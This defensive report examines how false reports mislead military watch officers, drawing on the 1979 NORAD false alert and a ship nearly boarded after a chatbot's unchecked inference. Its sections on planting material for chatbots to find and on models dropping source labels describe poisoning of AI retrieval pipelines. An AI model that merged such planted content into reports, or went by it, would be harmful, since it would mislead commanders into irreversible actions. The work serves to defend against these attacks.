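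Officers checked data from the satellites and radar stations that would have detected the missiles, found no sign of them, and called off the alert within minutes. Data simulating an attack, which most accounts describe as an exercise tape, had got into the live warning system. NORAD later set up a separate testing site to keep test data off the live computers.

By this report's definitions, the 1979 alert was a fault, whereas loading the tape on purpose would have been a system compromise. But an adversary could use the same weakness from outside. Exercise planners produce realistic orders, maps and intelligence summaries that look real without their "exercise" headings, so the adversary only has to obtain a copy, remove the heading and pass it on.

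In 1979, the several command posts that showed the attack also seemed to confirm one another, but they were all receiving the same data from NORAD. An adversary who can plant a report in a source that several teams share creates the same false confirmation without further effort.

### Planting material for a chatbot to find

The ship case has a vulnerability that did not exist in 1979. An adversary cannot easily add false intercepts to a classified database, but anyone can publish a false port notice or news story. If a chatbot searches both the database and public sources and merges the results, the false item can end up in a classified report. Readers may then take the classification, which only marks how secret the report is, as a sign that the content is sound. According to Israel National News, intelligence officials have warned that corrupted data could lead AI systems to conclusions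 that cause catastrophic decisions.

Chatbots sometimes repeat planted stories. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested 11 chatbots in June 2025 on false claims then spreading online. Of 330 answers, 94 (28%) contained false information, 198 corrected the claim and 38 gave no real answer. The chatbots most often repeated the claim that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran to support its government, which an analyst watching for Chinese help to Iran might easily have asked about. The AI Incident Database lists coverage of a 2024 audit in which chatbots repeated stories from fake local news sites about a third of the time.

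NewsGuard chose claims it knew to be false, so 28% is not the error rate for ordinary questions. Newer models may do better. The audit also tested public chatbots, not military systems, though a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones.

Nobody has shown that an adversary has caused a military operation by this method. But in the ship case, a false claim about a ship's cargo passed through a chatbot, a report and a distribution list before anyone opened the evidence, and a planted claim could have spread the same way. A country that wanted a quarrel between the United States and China would have had a motive to plant such a claim.

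The planners in the NATO experiment should have trusted the formal reports over the video, but the officials who received the ship report should have distrusted it even though it was formal. A team that ranks context by how official it looks will get one of these cases wrong, so it has to find out where each claim came from.

### Tracing a report to its origin

The officer with the freighter on radar should first find the person or instrument that originally observed missiles at the port, which often takes only a phone call or two. The officer needs to know who saw the missiles, when, and how they knew what was in the crates. A report that traces back only to a chatbot's inference or a deleted post may still be worth following up, but it doesn't justify a boarding.

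Tracing would have exposed the ship report, because its claim about the cargo began with the chatbot. Tracing exposed the SalamPix pictures only after newsrooms had published them, and partly through a photographer's admission. A long supply chain makes tracing slow, and a supplier may have good reasons for refusing to name its source.

The origin of a report may be dishonest. An agent working for the adversary will describe seeing the missiles, just as an agent who has seen them will. A sincere witness may also have seen a staged scene, since an adversary can load empty crates in view of someone likely to report it. The officer should therefore also ask whether the adversary could have known that this witness was watching.

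### Counting origins instead of reports

Ten reports that share one origin are hardly better evidence than one, for the same reason that a second sensor adds little if the same decoy fools both. In a harmless example, outlets in several countries covered the story of the Chinese ship, but most were repeating CNN's report, which relied on a small group of anonymous sources.

Some of the retellings made the evidence look stronger than it was. Ynet attributed the boarding preparations and the airborne aircraft to all four sources. The Indian Express attributed one source's two remarks to two people. The headline of TechRadar's *It almost started a war* changed components for a weapons programme into "nuclear arms on board". A reader who noticed only where all three agreed could overcount the witnesses and be wrong about the cargo, although none of the outlets meant to deceive.

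Teams can keep a short list of original sources beside each important conclusion. If the officer has four reports about the freighter and three of them cite the same local news site, the list has two entries. The list can still overcount, because an adversary can open several social media accounts that appear unrelated, and AFP reports that impostors already pose as open-source investigators. If the officer can't establish that two anonymous accounts are separate, it's safer to count them as one.

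AI can give reports a shared origin that doesn't appear in any citation. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an opinion article warning that American agencies will probably rely on the same underlying models, built from overlapping data. Two analysts at different agencies could then cite different documents and still repeat the same model's misreading. When a model interpreted the documents, a list of origins should therefore include the model as well.

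### Keeping labels through every rewriting

Someone who rewrites a claim can drop the record of where it came from, even if that record was thorough. The invented example below shows how this might happen to a ship's manifest.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Analyst's notes | The manifest lists "industrial rotors" (intercepted copy). They could be centrifuge parts (chatbot's inference, nobody has checked). |
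| After AI puts the notes into a standard format without labels | The vessel is carrying centrifuge parts. |
| After AI puts the notes into a standard format with labels | The manifest lists industrial rotors (intercepted copy). They may be centrifuge parts (chatbot's inference, unchecked). |

A commander who reads the last version can see what to check and whom to ask. A language model may drop the source and status labels when it rewrites a report, so software can store them in separate fields for each claim, let the model rewrite only the wording, and then reattach them. The software should mark as unsourced any sentence in the finished report that matches no stored claim, since the model might have added it on its own or been prompted to by an adversary's text.

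Labels should also record disagreement. The article summarised by HeadTopics describes how, in 2011, President Obama's advisers gave different estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan, though they had seen much the same intelligence. In its hypothetical example, an AI merges their views into a probability of 63.7%, which would sound precise but hide who doubted the evidence and why.

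Labelling whole reports as, for example, "AI-assisted" would soon be useless. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people had used the US defence department's AI platform within five months. If nearly every report carries the label, readers will stop noticing it, as crews stop heeding an alarm that sounds all the time. Labelling individual claims takes more work, and many labels make a page harder to read, so a team could label only the claims on which a decision depends.

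Systems also have to share labels. Business Today, citing Bloomberg, reports that an American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 civilians. Years earlier, an analyst had noted in one digital tool that the former naval site was now a school, but nobody had linked that tool to the main target database, so the planners did not have the correct label.

Careful source labels do not protect against a claim that was false when it entered the system. A forged notice will still carry the label "port authority notice", and the label may make it more convincing, just as false citations make an AI's explanation more convincing.

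### Signed provenance and watermarks

Provenance is a checkable record of where data came from and what was done to it. For images, the best-known standard is C2PA, named after the coalition of technology and media companies that develops it. A camera or program that follows the standard computes a short fingerprint of the image file, adds details such as the time and the device, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public certificate can check the signature. If someone later changes the picture, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the record. Editing software can add its own signed entry describing the change.

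A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the scene was real or the description true. A camera will sign a photograph of a decoy, and the Revolutionary Guards could sign their own pictures. Most images carry no signature, and websites often strip the signature record from uploaded files, so a missing signature usually means little.

A missing signature means much more when a team knows that every genuine item should have one. A navy that buys satellite images can require its suppliers to sign them, then treat any unsigned image attributed to a supplier as suspect. This would take some effort to set up, but it would stop an outsider from passing off a forgery as the supplier's work.

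Watermarks such as Google's SynthID mark synthetic images instead of genuine ones. Finding one is strong evidence that AI had a part in the image, but its absence is only weak evidence that the image is real, because an image from another company's generator won't carry Google's mark. Suppose half the images a team receives are fake, 30% of the fakes carry a mark that its software can detect, and no genuine image does. Finding no mark then lowers the chance that an image is fake only from 50% to 41%.

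A mark can also mislead, because Google's editing tools may add one to a genuine photograph that someone has only retouched. An adversary could exploit this to get a team to reject a real picture, so the team should look for an unedited copy before dismissing the content.

### Genuine images with false captions

Signatures, watermarks and deepfake detectors all check the file, so a genuine image with a false caption passes all of them. An adversary can caption a real two-year-old photograph of a burning fuel depot with last night's date and another city. The Tehran Times picture was miscaptioned as well as altered. Apart from the added damage, it showed Bahrain under a caption about Qatar.

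To catch a false caption, the operator has to check the image against the place and time given in the caption. Searching for earlier copies will often reveal that the photograph is old. Comparing roads, coastlines and rooflines with a map can show that it depicts somewhere else, and shadows or weather can contradict the stated hour. These checks will not expose a recent, previously unpublished picture that the adversary took in the right place, and if its caption is false only about who lit a fire, no examination of the picture will reveal that.

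### An image from a second supplier

A team can often check what a place looks like by getting another picture of it. When militants attacked the airport at Niamey, in Niger, images circulated that supposedly showed the main civilian terminal on fire. Vantor told AFP that its own satellite images helped confirm that these were fakes, almost certainly made with AI. This check did not depend on finding flaws in the images, so it would have worked equally well on a perfect forgery or a genuine photograph of a different fire.

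A second image used to check the first has to come from a different satellite or aircraft, because two dealers may sell copies of the same picture. It also needs a capture time. An image that shows no damage doesn't contradict a report of a fire if it was taken before the fire, and if it was taken several days later, it may show only that someone has cleared the wreckage.

This step is hardest during a war, as the restrictions on images of the Gulf showed. A team that relies on commercial imagery should find out in advance which suppliers might withhold it, and try to arrange access to a supplier in another country. It can also keep its own dated pictures of the sites it cares about, since an older image was enough to expose the Qatar forgery.

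A second image will repeat the error if the scene is staged, and it cannot show what is hidden from view. No satellite could have settled what the Chinese ship was carrying. Cargo can be checked against a second record from someone with a different reason to keep it, such as the port that loaded the ship or the insurer that covered the voyage.

### Checking before the step that cannot be undone

These checks can take minutes or days, and some commanders will object that they cannot wait. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Applied Cognitive Effects Newsletter* (2026), drawing on articles about Ukraine's army, warns that central validation can slow NATO down where speed is decisive. It describes Ukrainian units that act on incomplete information because conditions change faster than analysts can confirm them.

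A team can meet part of this objection by requiring the check before any action it cannot reverse. Both near misses went roughly this way. In 1979 aircraft took off while officers were still asking the radar stations what they had seen, and nobody launched a missile. In 2026 the military had aircraft in the air before officials looked closely at the report, and nobody boarded the ship. But nothing published shows that a rule required the second check, so it may have happened by luck. A rule could forbid boarding a ship because of its cargo until a named person has read the manifest itself.

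Preparations also have consequences, because the other side can see them. Within days of the 1979 alert, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter about the danger it had created. An adversary may plant a report only to provoke these preparations, since aircraft circling a Chinese ship could cause a crisis even without a boarding. While the check is under way, a team should choose preparations the other side is unlikely to notice, such as briefing a boarding party before sending aircraft.

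## Training operators to suspect deception and testing the result

Watch officers trace a report to its origin or ask for a second image only once they doubt what they have. Intelligence organisations train people to raise such doubts. The best-known method they teach for weighing rival explanations is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Heuer (1999) set out for working analysts in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. Richards Heuer had spent 24 years as a CIA operations officer. According to the CIA's *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, one of his last assignments in the United States was to research and teach how opposing services deceive.

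Heuer's method is meant to counter the tendency to accept the first explanation that seems to fit. Analysts rate each piece of evidence against every explanation at once, so they can consider "this is staged" alongside the others from the start.

### A matrix with "staged" in it

*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes the method's eight steps. In the invented example below, a watch officer applies them to the freighter that left port at two in the morning after a report that smugglers had loaded missiles there.

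1. List the possible explanations, but no more than about seven. The freighter may be on ordinary trade, with the report an honest mistake. It may be carrying missiles. Or someone may have staged the affair to get a harmless ship boarded.
2. List the evidence, including anything that ought to be there and is missing.
3. Draw a matrix with the explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, and rate each item against every explanation before moving to the next item.
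4. Delete items that fit every explanation, and reconsider the explanations.
5. Compare the columns. The likeliest explanation is the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favour.
6. Find the few items on which the conclusion depends, and ask what would follow if they were wrong.
7. Report how likely each explanation is, including the ones that lost.
8. Write down which future events would show that the conclusion was mistaken.

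| Evidence | Ordinary trade | Missiles aboard | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ship left at two in the morning | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| A report says smugglers loaded missiles | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Nobody can trace the report to a witness | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| The ship keeps to its usual route and broadcasts its identity | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
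| Items against | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The officer deletes the hour of departure because it fits every explanation, and "staged" ranks first because nothing counts against it. The extra column for staging helps by giving the officer a reason to care that nobody can trace the report. But "staged" will keep ranking first too easily under a rule that counts contrary evidence, because a capable adversary could arrange almost any evidence, and a vague suspicion of staging is therefore consistent with whatever the officer finds.

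The officer can reduce this problem by making the suspicion specific enough to test. The suspicion that a rival government planted the report to provoke a boarding could be shown to be wrong, for instance if the report reached the watch centre only after the ship was out of reach.

Counting also ignores how strong each item is. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) give an example in which four items strongly support explanation A and one strongly contradicts it, while one item weakly supports explanation B and one weakly contradicts it. The rule ranks B higher because it uses only the contradictions.

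The rule also leaves out how common each explanation was to begin with, which Bayes' rule includes. In the table below, the officer starts with 1,000 similar departures and works out how many of each kind would produce the same evidence. The figures are invented.

| | Ordinary trade | Missiles aboard | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departures out of 1,000 | 990 | 8 | 2 |
| Share that would prompt such a report | 1% | 50% | 100% |
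| Share of those whose report nobody can trace | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Share of those that keep to the route and broadcast | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Departures that fit all the evidence | 4.95 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Chance of each explanation | 66% | 7% | 27% |

Ordinary trade is now the most likely explanation, because staged departures are so rare. Boarding looks unwise under both methods. But an officer who counts contradictions will be certain of a plot, while one who uses Bayes' rule will think a mistaken report is more likely and still consider a plot possible.

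### Checklists for a possible deceiver

The officer needs some basis for guessing that two departures in 1,000 are staged. Heuer and Randolph Pherson's handbook of analytic techniques has checklists for this, such as MOM (motive, opportunity and means).

| Subject | What to ask | For the freighter |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Who gains if we believe this? | A government that wants us to board another country's ship |
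| Opportunity | Can they reach a source that we read? | Anyone can send a tip to the local news site that the report cites |
| Means | Do they have the skill and resources? | A false tip needs very little of either |
| Past practice | Have they done this before, and in this way? | Compare earlier incidents at the same port |
| Control of the source | Could they have shaped what this source saw or passed on? | Unknown until someone finds the witness |

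These questions differ in how much they help. A hostile government has a motive to deceive on most days, and usually the means, so answering "yes" to either question does little to distinguish a false report from a true one. The answer about control of the source varies from report to report, so it can change the odds that a particular report is false.

A checklist can also do harm if people apply it only to reports they dislike. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes a 1989 study in which Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner gave pairs of Army intelligence analysts a battlefield scenario and asked which of three routes an enemy would take. The analysts then received 45 reports that supported the two most likely routes equally, but their confidence in their first choice tended to rise. They usually recognised that some reports contradicted that choice,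 but gave those reports less weight and sometimes dismissed them as deliberate deception. A team can guard against this by running the checklist on the report it finds most convincing before looking at any that contradict it.

Sheen (2021) writes in *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* that the handbook outlines procedures for evaluating its techniques. No controlled trial of the deception checklists appears to be public.

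### What the trials found

Researchers have tested the matrix itself several times. The oldest test, Robert Folker's comparison of the method with less formal analysis, had the most favourable result. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) described it as finding significant advantages, but Cheikes and colleagues considered its results mixed because the method helped analysts find the right answer to only one of two problems.

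Their own experiment, reported in a 2008 journal article with Paul Lehner as first author, had 24 participants from a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. Everyone read 60 pieces of evidence about the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa, whose cause remains unsettled. After every 15 pieces, they divided 100 points of confidence among three explanations. Half of the participants filled in a matrix as they read.

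The researchers then measured how strongly the weight people gave new evidence correlated with their existing beliefs. Among people without analytic experience, the correlation was 0.77 without the matrix and 0.19 with it, so the matrix greatly reduced their bias. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without the matrix and 0.30 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. These groups had only five to seven members each. The matrix did not make either kind of participant significantly more likely to abandon an explanation they had favoured early on.

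Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, ran a larger trial with 50 trainee analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. A randomly chosen half first took a half-day course in the method. All the analysts judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 characteristics and each tribe's share of the population. Under Bayes' rule, the Conda tribe was the most likely, at 46%. Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities that the same analysts gave afterwards.

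| | Trained in the method | Not yet trained |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Average total of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
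| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The trained analysts were no more accurate, and the differences in the error and in the total could be due to chance. They were much better at judging which items were useful, but this did not improve their conclusions. Few followed the method closely, and only five of the 25 relied on contrary evidence alone, as it requires.

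Ignoring population shares matters most when judging deception, because staging is usually a rare explanation. By the published figures, an analyst who weighed all 12 items perfectly but ignored the shares would rate the Acanda tribe most likely, at 36%, although only 5% of people belong to it.

The analysts never had to consider deception, because the scenario told them that a truth serum had made the man's answers accurate. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, studied a problem closer to an operator's. They had 227 Canadian graduates judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, using background checks and informants with different reliability grades. The method gave no advantage on any of several tests of consistent reasoning. Its users also treated evidence that favoured neither explanation as though it favoured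 one. In the freighter's case, an operator making the same error would presumably give a doubtful report some credit merely because it mentions missiles.

Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment in which people using the method rated two items that always occurred together as if they were separate evidence. Pointing out the overlap made this worse. A team that uses a matrix should therefore give each original source one row, even if several reports repeat it.

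Martha Whitesmith tested the version of the method that Britain's Cabinet Office taught to the country's intelligence community, using a case adapted from the intelligence about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. The method did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which evidence arrived, though the experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The possibility that a source was lying influenced participants' judgments of credibility more than any other factor. People may therefore need less encouragement to suspect deception than trainers assume, and more help deciding when suspicion is justified.

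Outside intelligence work, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues studied 191 law students in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*. They taught some students the method and gave the others general information about bias. Both groups mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect, and their judgments of guilt did not differ. Only about a third of those taught the method reported using its matrix.

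Otzipka and Volbert published the newest trial in April 2026. They had 159 psychologists and psychology students, all familiar with how experts assess witnesses in Germany, read about an alleged case of child sexual abuse. Each participant imagined working for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers, or the court. Those working for the defence gave more emphasis to evidence against the witness than those working for the alleged victim's lawyers did. The matrix method had no significant effect on this bias or on how credible participants found the witness. The comparison group was already following German practice, which requires experts to test alternative explanations. The result therefore shows that the matrix added little to that practice, but not whether the practice itself helps.

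### What the method's defenders reply

Heuer argued in 2005 that such techniques almost certainly do no harm and probably do good. The trials contradict the claim of no harm, at least for users who become less consistent or forget how common each explanation is. Other defenders value the record that the method leaves. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, which first described the method, recommends it to analysts who want to show what they considered and how they reached a judgment. Houck's *Thinking in Columns, Not Tunnels* makes a similar case for its use by forensic scientists, who have to open their reasoning to challenge. Keatley's *Prioritizing patterns in evidence* (2025) illustrates the method by ranking explanations of a real homicide, but does not compare it with any alternative.

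This is a good reason to write the matrix down, but it does less to justify trusting the result. Nine of the 25 trained analysts reached conclusions that did not match their own matrices, so a reviewer of those nine matrices would have been checking reasoning the analysts had not used.

Defenders can also object that a tidy 12-item puzzle is very unlike real analysis, where the matrix stops people forgetting things. Dhami and colleagues answer that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a murky one. That does not quite follow, since nobody needs a memory aid for 12 items. But the Iowa experiment had 60 items, and the matrix did not help experienced analysts there either.

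A reader on the annotation site Hypothesis suggests that studies may find no effect because Heuer's teaching has already reduced confirmation bias among analysts. This could explain why experienced people gained less, but it would also mean that further training can add little.

Teams can keep the useful parts of the method but replace the count with estimates of likelihood. Before anyone argues for one explanation, they can list the possible ones, including a specific way an adversary could have staged the evidence. They can then start from how common each explanation is and estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be if that explanation were true.

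Combining people's judgments can also reduce error. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across all 50 analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. Most of the gain came from the first two or three people. Averaging random numbers reduced error by a similar amount, so much of this gain came from cancelling out extreme answers rather than from shared insight. Averaging also does not protect against a planted report that has misled everyone.

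### Recent work on AI-assisted analysis

No controlled trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether deception training makes operators better at telling manipulated outputs from genuine ones, with or without AI. The nearest recent study of AI advice, *LLM Forensic Evaluation* by Nias, Aryal and colleagues, looks at how convincing the advice appears. It collected 240 language-model answers to practical problems, such as whether an approaching object was a ship and whether to engage it. People scored the answers from 1 to 5. On average, they found the answers plausible and easy to act on, but gave only 2.43 for how clearly the answers showed their sources and assumptions.

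The raters agreed poorly with one another, scoring between 0.04 and 0.23, where 1 means perfect agreement. An organisation therefore needs cases whose true answer it already knows to find out whether its analysts handle AI advice well, rather than a panel's opinion on whether the results look sensible.

### Building a realistic exercise

Organisers should mix manipulated cases with genuine ones without announcing which are which or that a test is under way. Operators who expect a trick, as the pilots in the simulator study did, will probably be too quick to suspect one. Staff can agree beforehand that exercises will happen sometime in the next few months. The cases should run on a separate system from which nobody can launch, board or fire anything, and one organiser should watch and be able to stop the exercise.

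Manipulated and genuine cases must otherwise look alike. If every manipulated case contains an alarming report, a team that rejects anything alarming will get a perfect score without learning anything useful. Organisers therefore need to include alarming reports that are true, dull reports that are false, and screens that look empty because something has been hidden.

Each operator should see the cases in a different random order, so that tiredness and practice don't affect the same cases for everyone. The order of evidence within a case matters too. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a review of earlier experiments, finds that the effect of this order probably depends on how much information people receive, how far they rely on memory, and whether they must account for their decisions. An exercise should match the real job in all three respects.

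Operators should record their decision and their confidence separately, because the two may not match. Karvetski and Mandel cite an experiment in which only 53% of analysts always chose the explanation they had rated more probable. That share rose to 83% after brief training in Bayes' rule. Organisers should also log the time each operator takes and any checks they make, since an operator who needs an hour to reach each correct answer would be too slow for a real watch room.

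Including an untrained comparison group helps separate the effect of training from that of practice. Dhami and colleagues randomly assigned analysts from the same intake to the two groups and trained the comparison group after the experiment, so nobody missed the course. An operations team can do the same by randomly choosing which shifts train first. Both groups should take the test before and after the training period, with new cases the second time. Some of the new cases should use a kind of trick that the course did not cover, because real adversaries will not use only the ones it did.

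In the debrief, organisers should explain which cases were manipulated and which check would have exposed each one. They should spend as much time on the genuine cases that operators rejected. If supervisors criticise operators only for being fooled, operators will protect themselves by accepting fewer cases.

### Suspicion that looks like skill

The following example is invented. A team judges 40 genuine and 40 manipulated cases before a training course, and another 40 of each afterwards.

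| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine cases accepted | 36 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Manipulated cases accepted | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Right decisions | 48 of 80 | 48 of 80 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.76 | 0.51 |

After training, the team accepts 16 manipulated cases instead of 28, but it also rejects 16 genuine cases instead of 4, so it still makes 32 errors in total.

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to study people watching for faint signals, separates the two things that may have changed. It assumes that each case leaves the operator with an impression of how genuine it looks, and that genuine cases look somewhat more genuine on average. The operator accepts any case above some personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impressions of genuine and manipulated cases, measured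 in standard deviations. It is zero for someone who cannot tell them apart at all. The formula is

d′ = z(share of genuine cases accepted) − z(share of manipulated cases accepted)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. Before training, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.70) is 0.52, so d′ is 0.76. Afterwards, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.40) is −0.25, which gives 0.51.

The course raised the team's threshold, which made the team more suspicious but no better at telling the cases apart. If sensitivity had stayed at 0.76 while the threshold moved to the same neutral position, the team would have been right in about 52 of the 80 cases.

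The drop in sensitivity could be due to chance. With this few cases, the margin of error for the difference is about 0.9 either way, more than three times the drop. The rise in rejected genuine cases is harder to attribute to chance because it is so large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.5 in d′, organisers would need roughly 250 judgments of each kind before the course and as many after it. To get that many, they would usually have to combine several operators' results.

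The formula assumes that impressions of both kinds of case follow bell curves of equal width. Organisers can check this with confidence ratings by recalculating d′ as though the team had accepted only the cases it was very sure of, then also those it was fairly sure of, and so on. If the results differ widely, a single d′ is misleading. The formula also fails if a team accepts every case of one kind, because z of 100% is infinite. Organisers then usually add half a case to each count.

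A warning to be careful gives operators no new information, so there is little reason to expect it to improve their discrimination. Checking a report does supply new information. Suppose the team skips the course and instead makes a phone call about every report it would have accepted. The calls expose half of the manipulated reports and wrongly cast doubt on one genuine report in 20. If the calls do not fail on the same cases that fool the operators, the team would then accept about 34 of the 40 genuine cases and 14 of the manipulated ones. It would judge about 60 cases correctly, with a d′ of 1.44.

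### What checking costs

Half of the cases in the exercise were manipulated, but the share is far smaller in most real jobs. The next table applies the same invented rates to 1,000 reports, of which 10 are manipulated.

| | Genuine reports rejected | Manipulated reports accepted | Phone calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 99 | 7 | None |
| After training in suspicion | 396 | 4 | None |
| No training, but a call before accepting any report | 144 | 3.5 | 898 |

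After the course, operators reject three more false reports but also 297 more true ones. This may still be worthwhile if accepting one false report could start a war and rejecting a true one only means a second look, but it clearly isn't if the reports are distress calls.

Calling about every report does better on both counts, but 898 calls of ten minutes each take 150 hours. An adversary can add to the delay by sending reports that are sure to be checked. Kosack and Krüger raise a similar worry in *Human-AI Collaboration in Cognitive Warfare* about their proposed system for detecting disinformation campaigns, which an adversary could weaken with decoys that set off false alerts. They have not tested the system or this attack. A team can limit the time by calling only about reports that would lead to an action it can't undo, plus a few others chosen at random so that an adversary can't tell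 which kinds go unchecked.

Rejecting a true report does more damage when people believe they have uncovered a deception. Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet intelligence officer whose case Heuer later analyzed, defected to the United States in 1964. Some CIA officers became convinced that Moscow had sent him to mislead them, and the agency confined him for about three years before it accepted that he was genuine. While the officers believed in a plot, even his accurate statements could look like part of it. A team can limit the damage by writing down, when it first suspects deception, what evidence would clear the source and the date by which it will review its suspicion.

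Checking can also reveal information to the adversary, as the Russian patrol did at Kotlyne. If a watch officer phones the harbour about one freighter, the staff there learn that someone is interested in it and may tell others. Asking for the day's full list of departures would get the same answer and reveal less. The team should first use sensors that only receive and records it already holds, because these reveal nothing. If it has to send an aircraft, it can choose a flight with another plausible purpose. In the Second World War, the Allies sent reconnaissance planes over convoys they had already located by reading German codes, so that the planes would appear to have found them.

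Announcing that a report is false also has a drawback, because it shows the forger which mistake gave it away. If the team stays silent, the forger may keep making the same mistake, but other teams may believe the report. Warning the recipients privately is usually the better compromise. The warning should say what is false but not how the team found out, unless the recipients need the method to check other reports.
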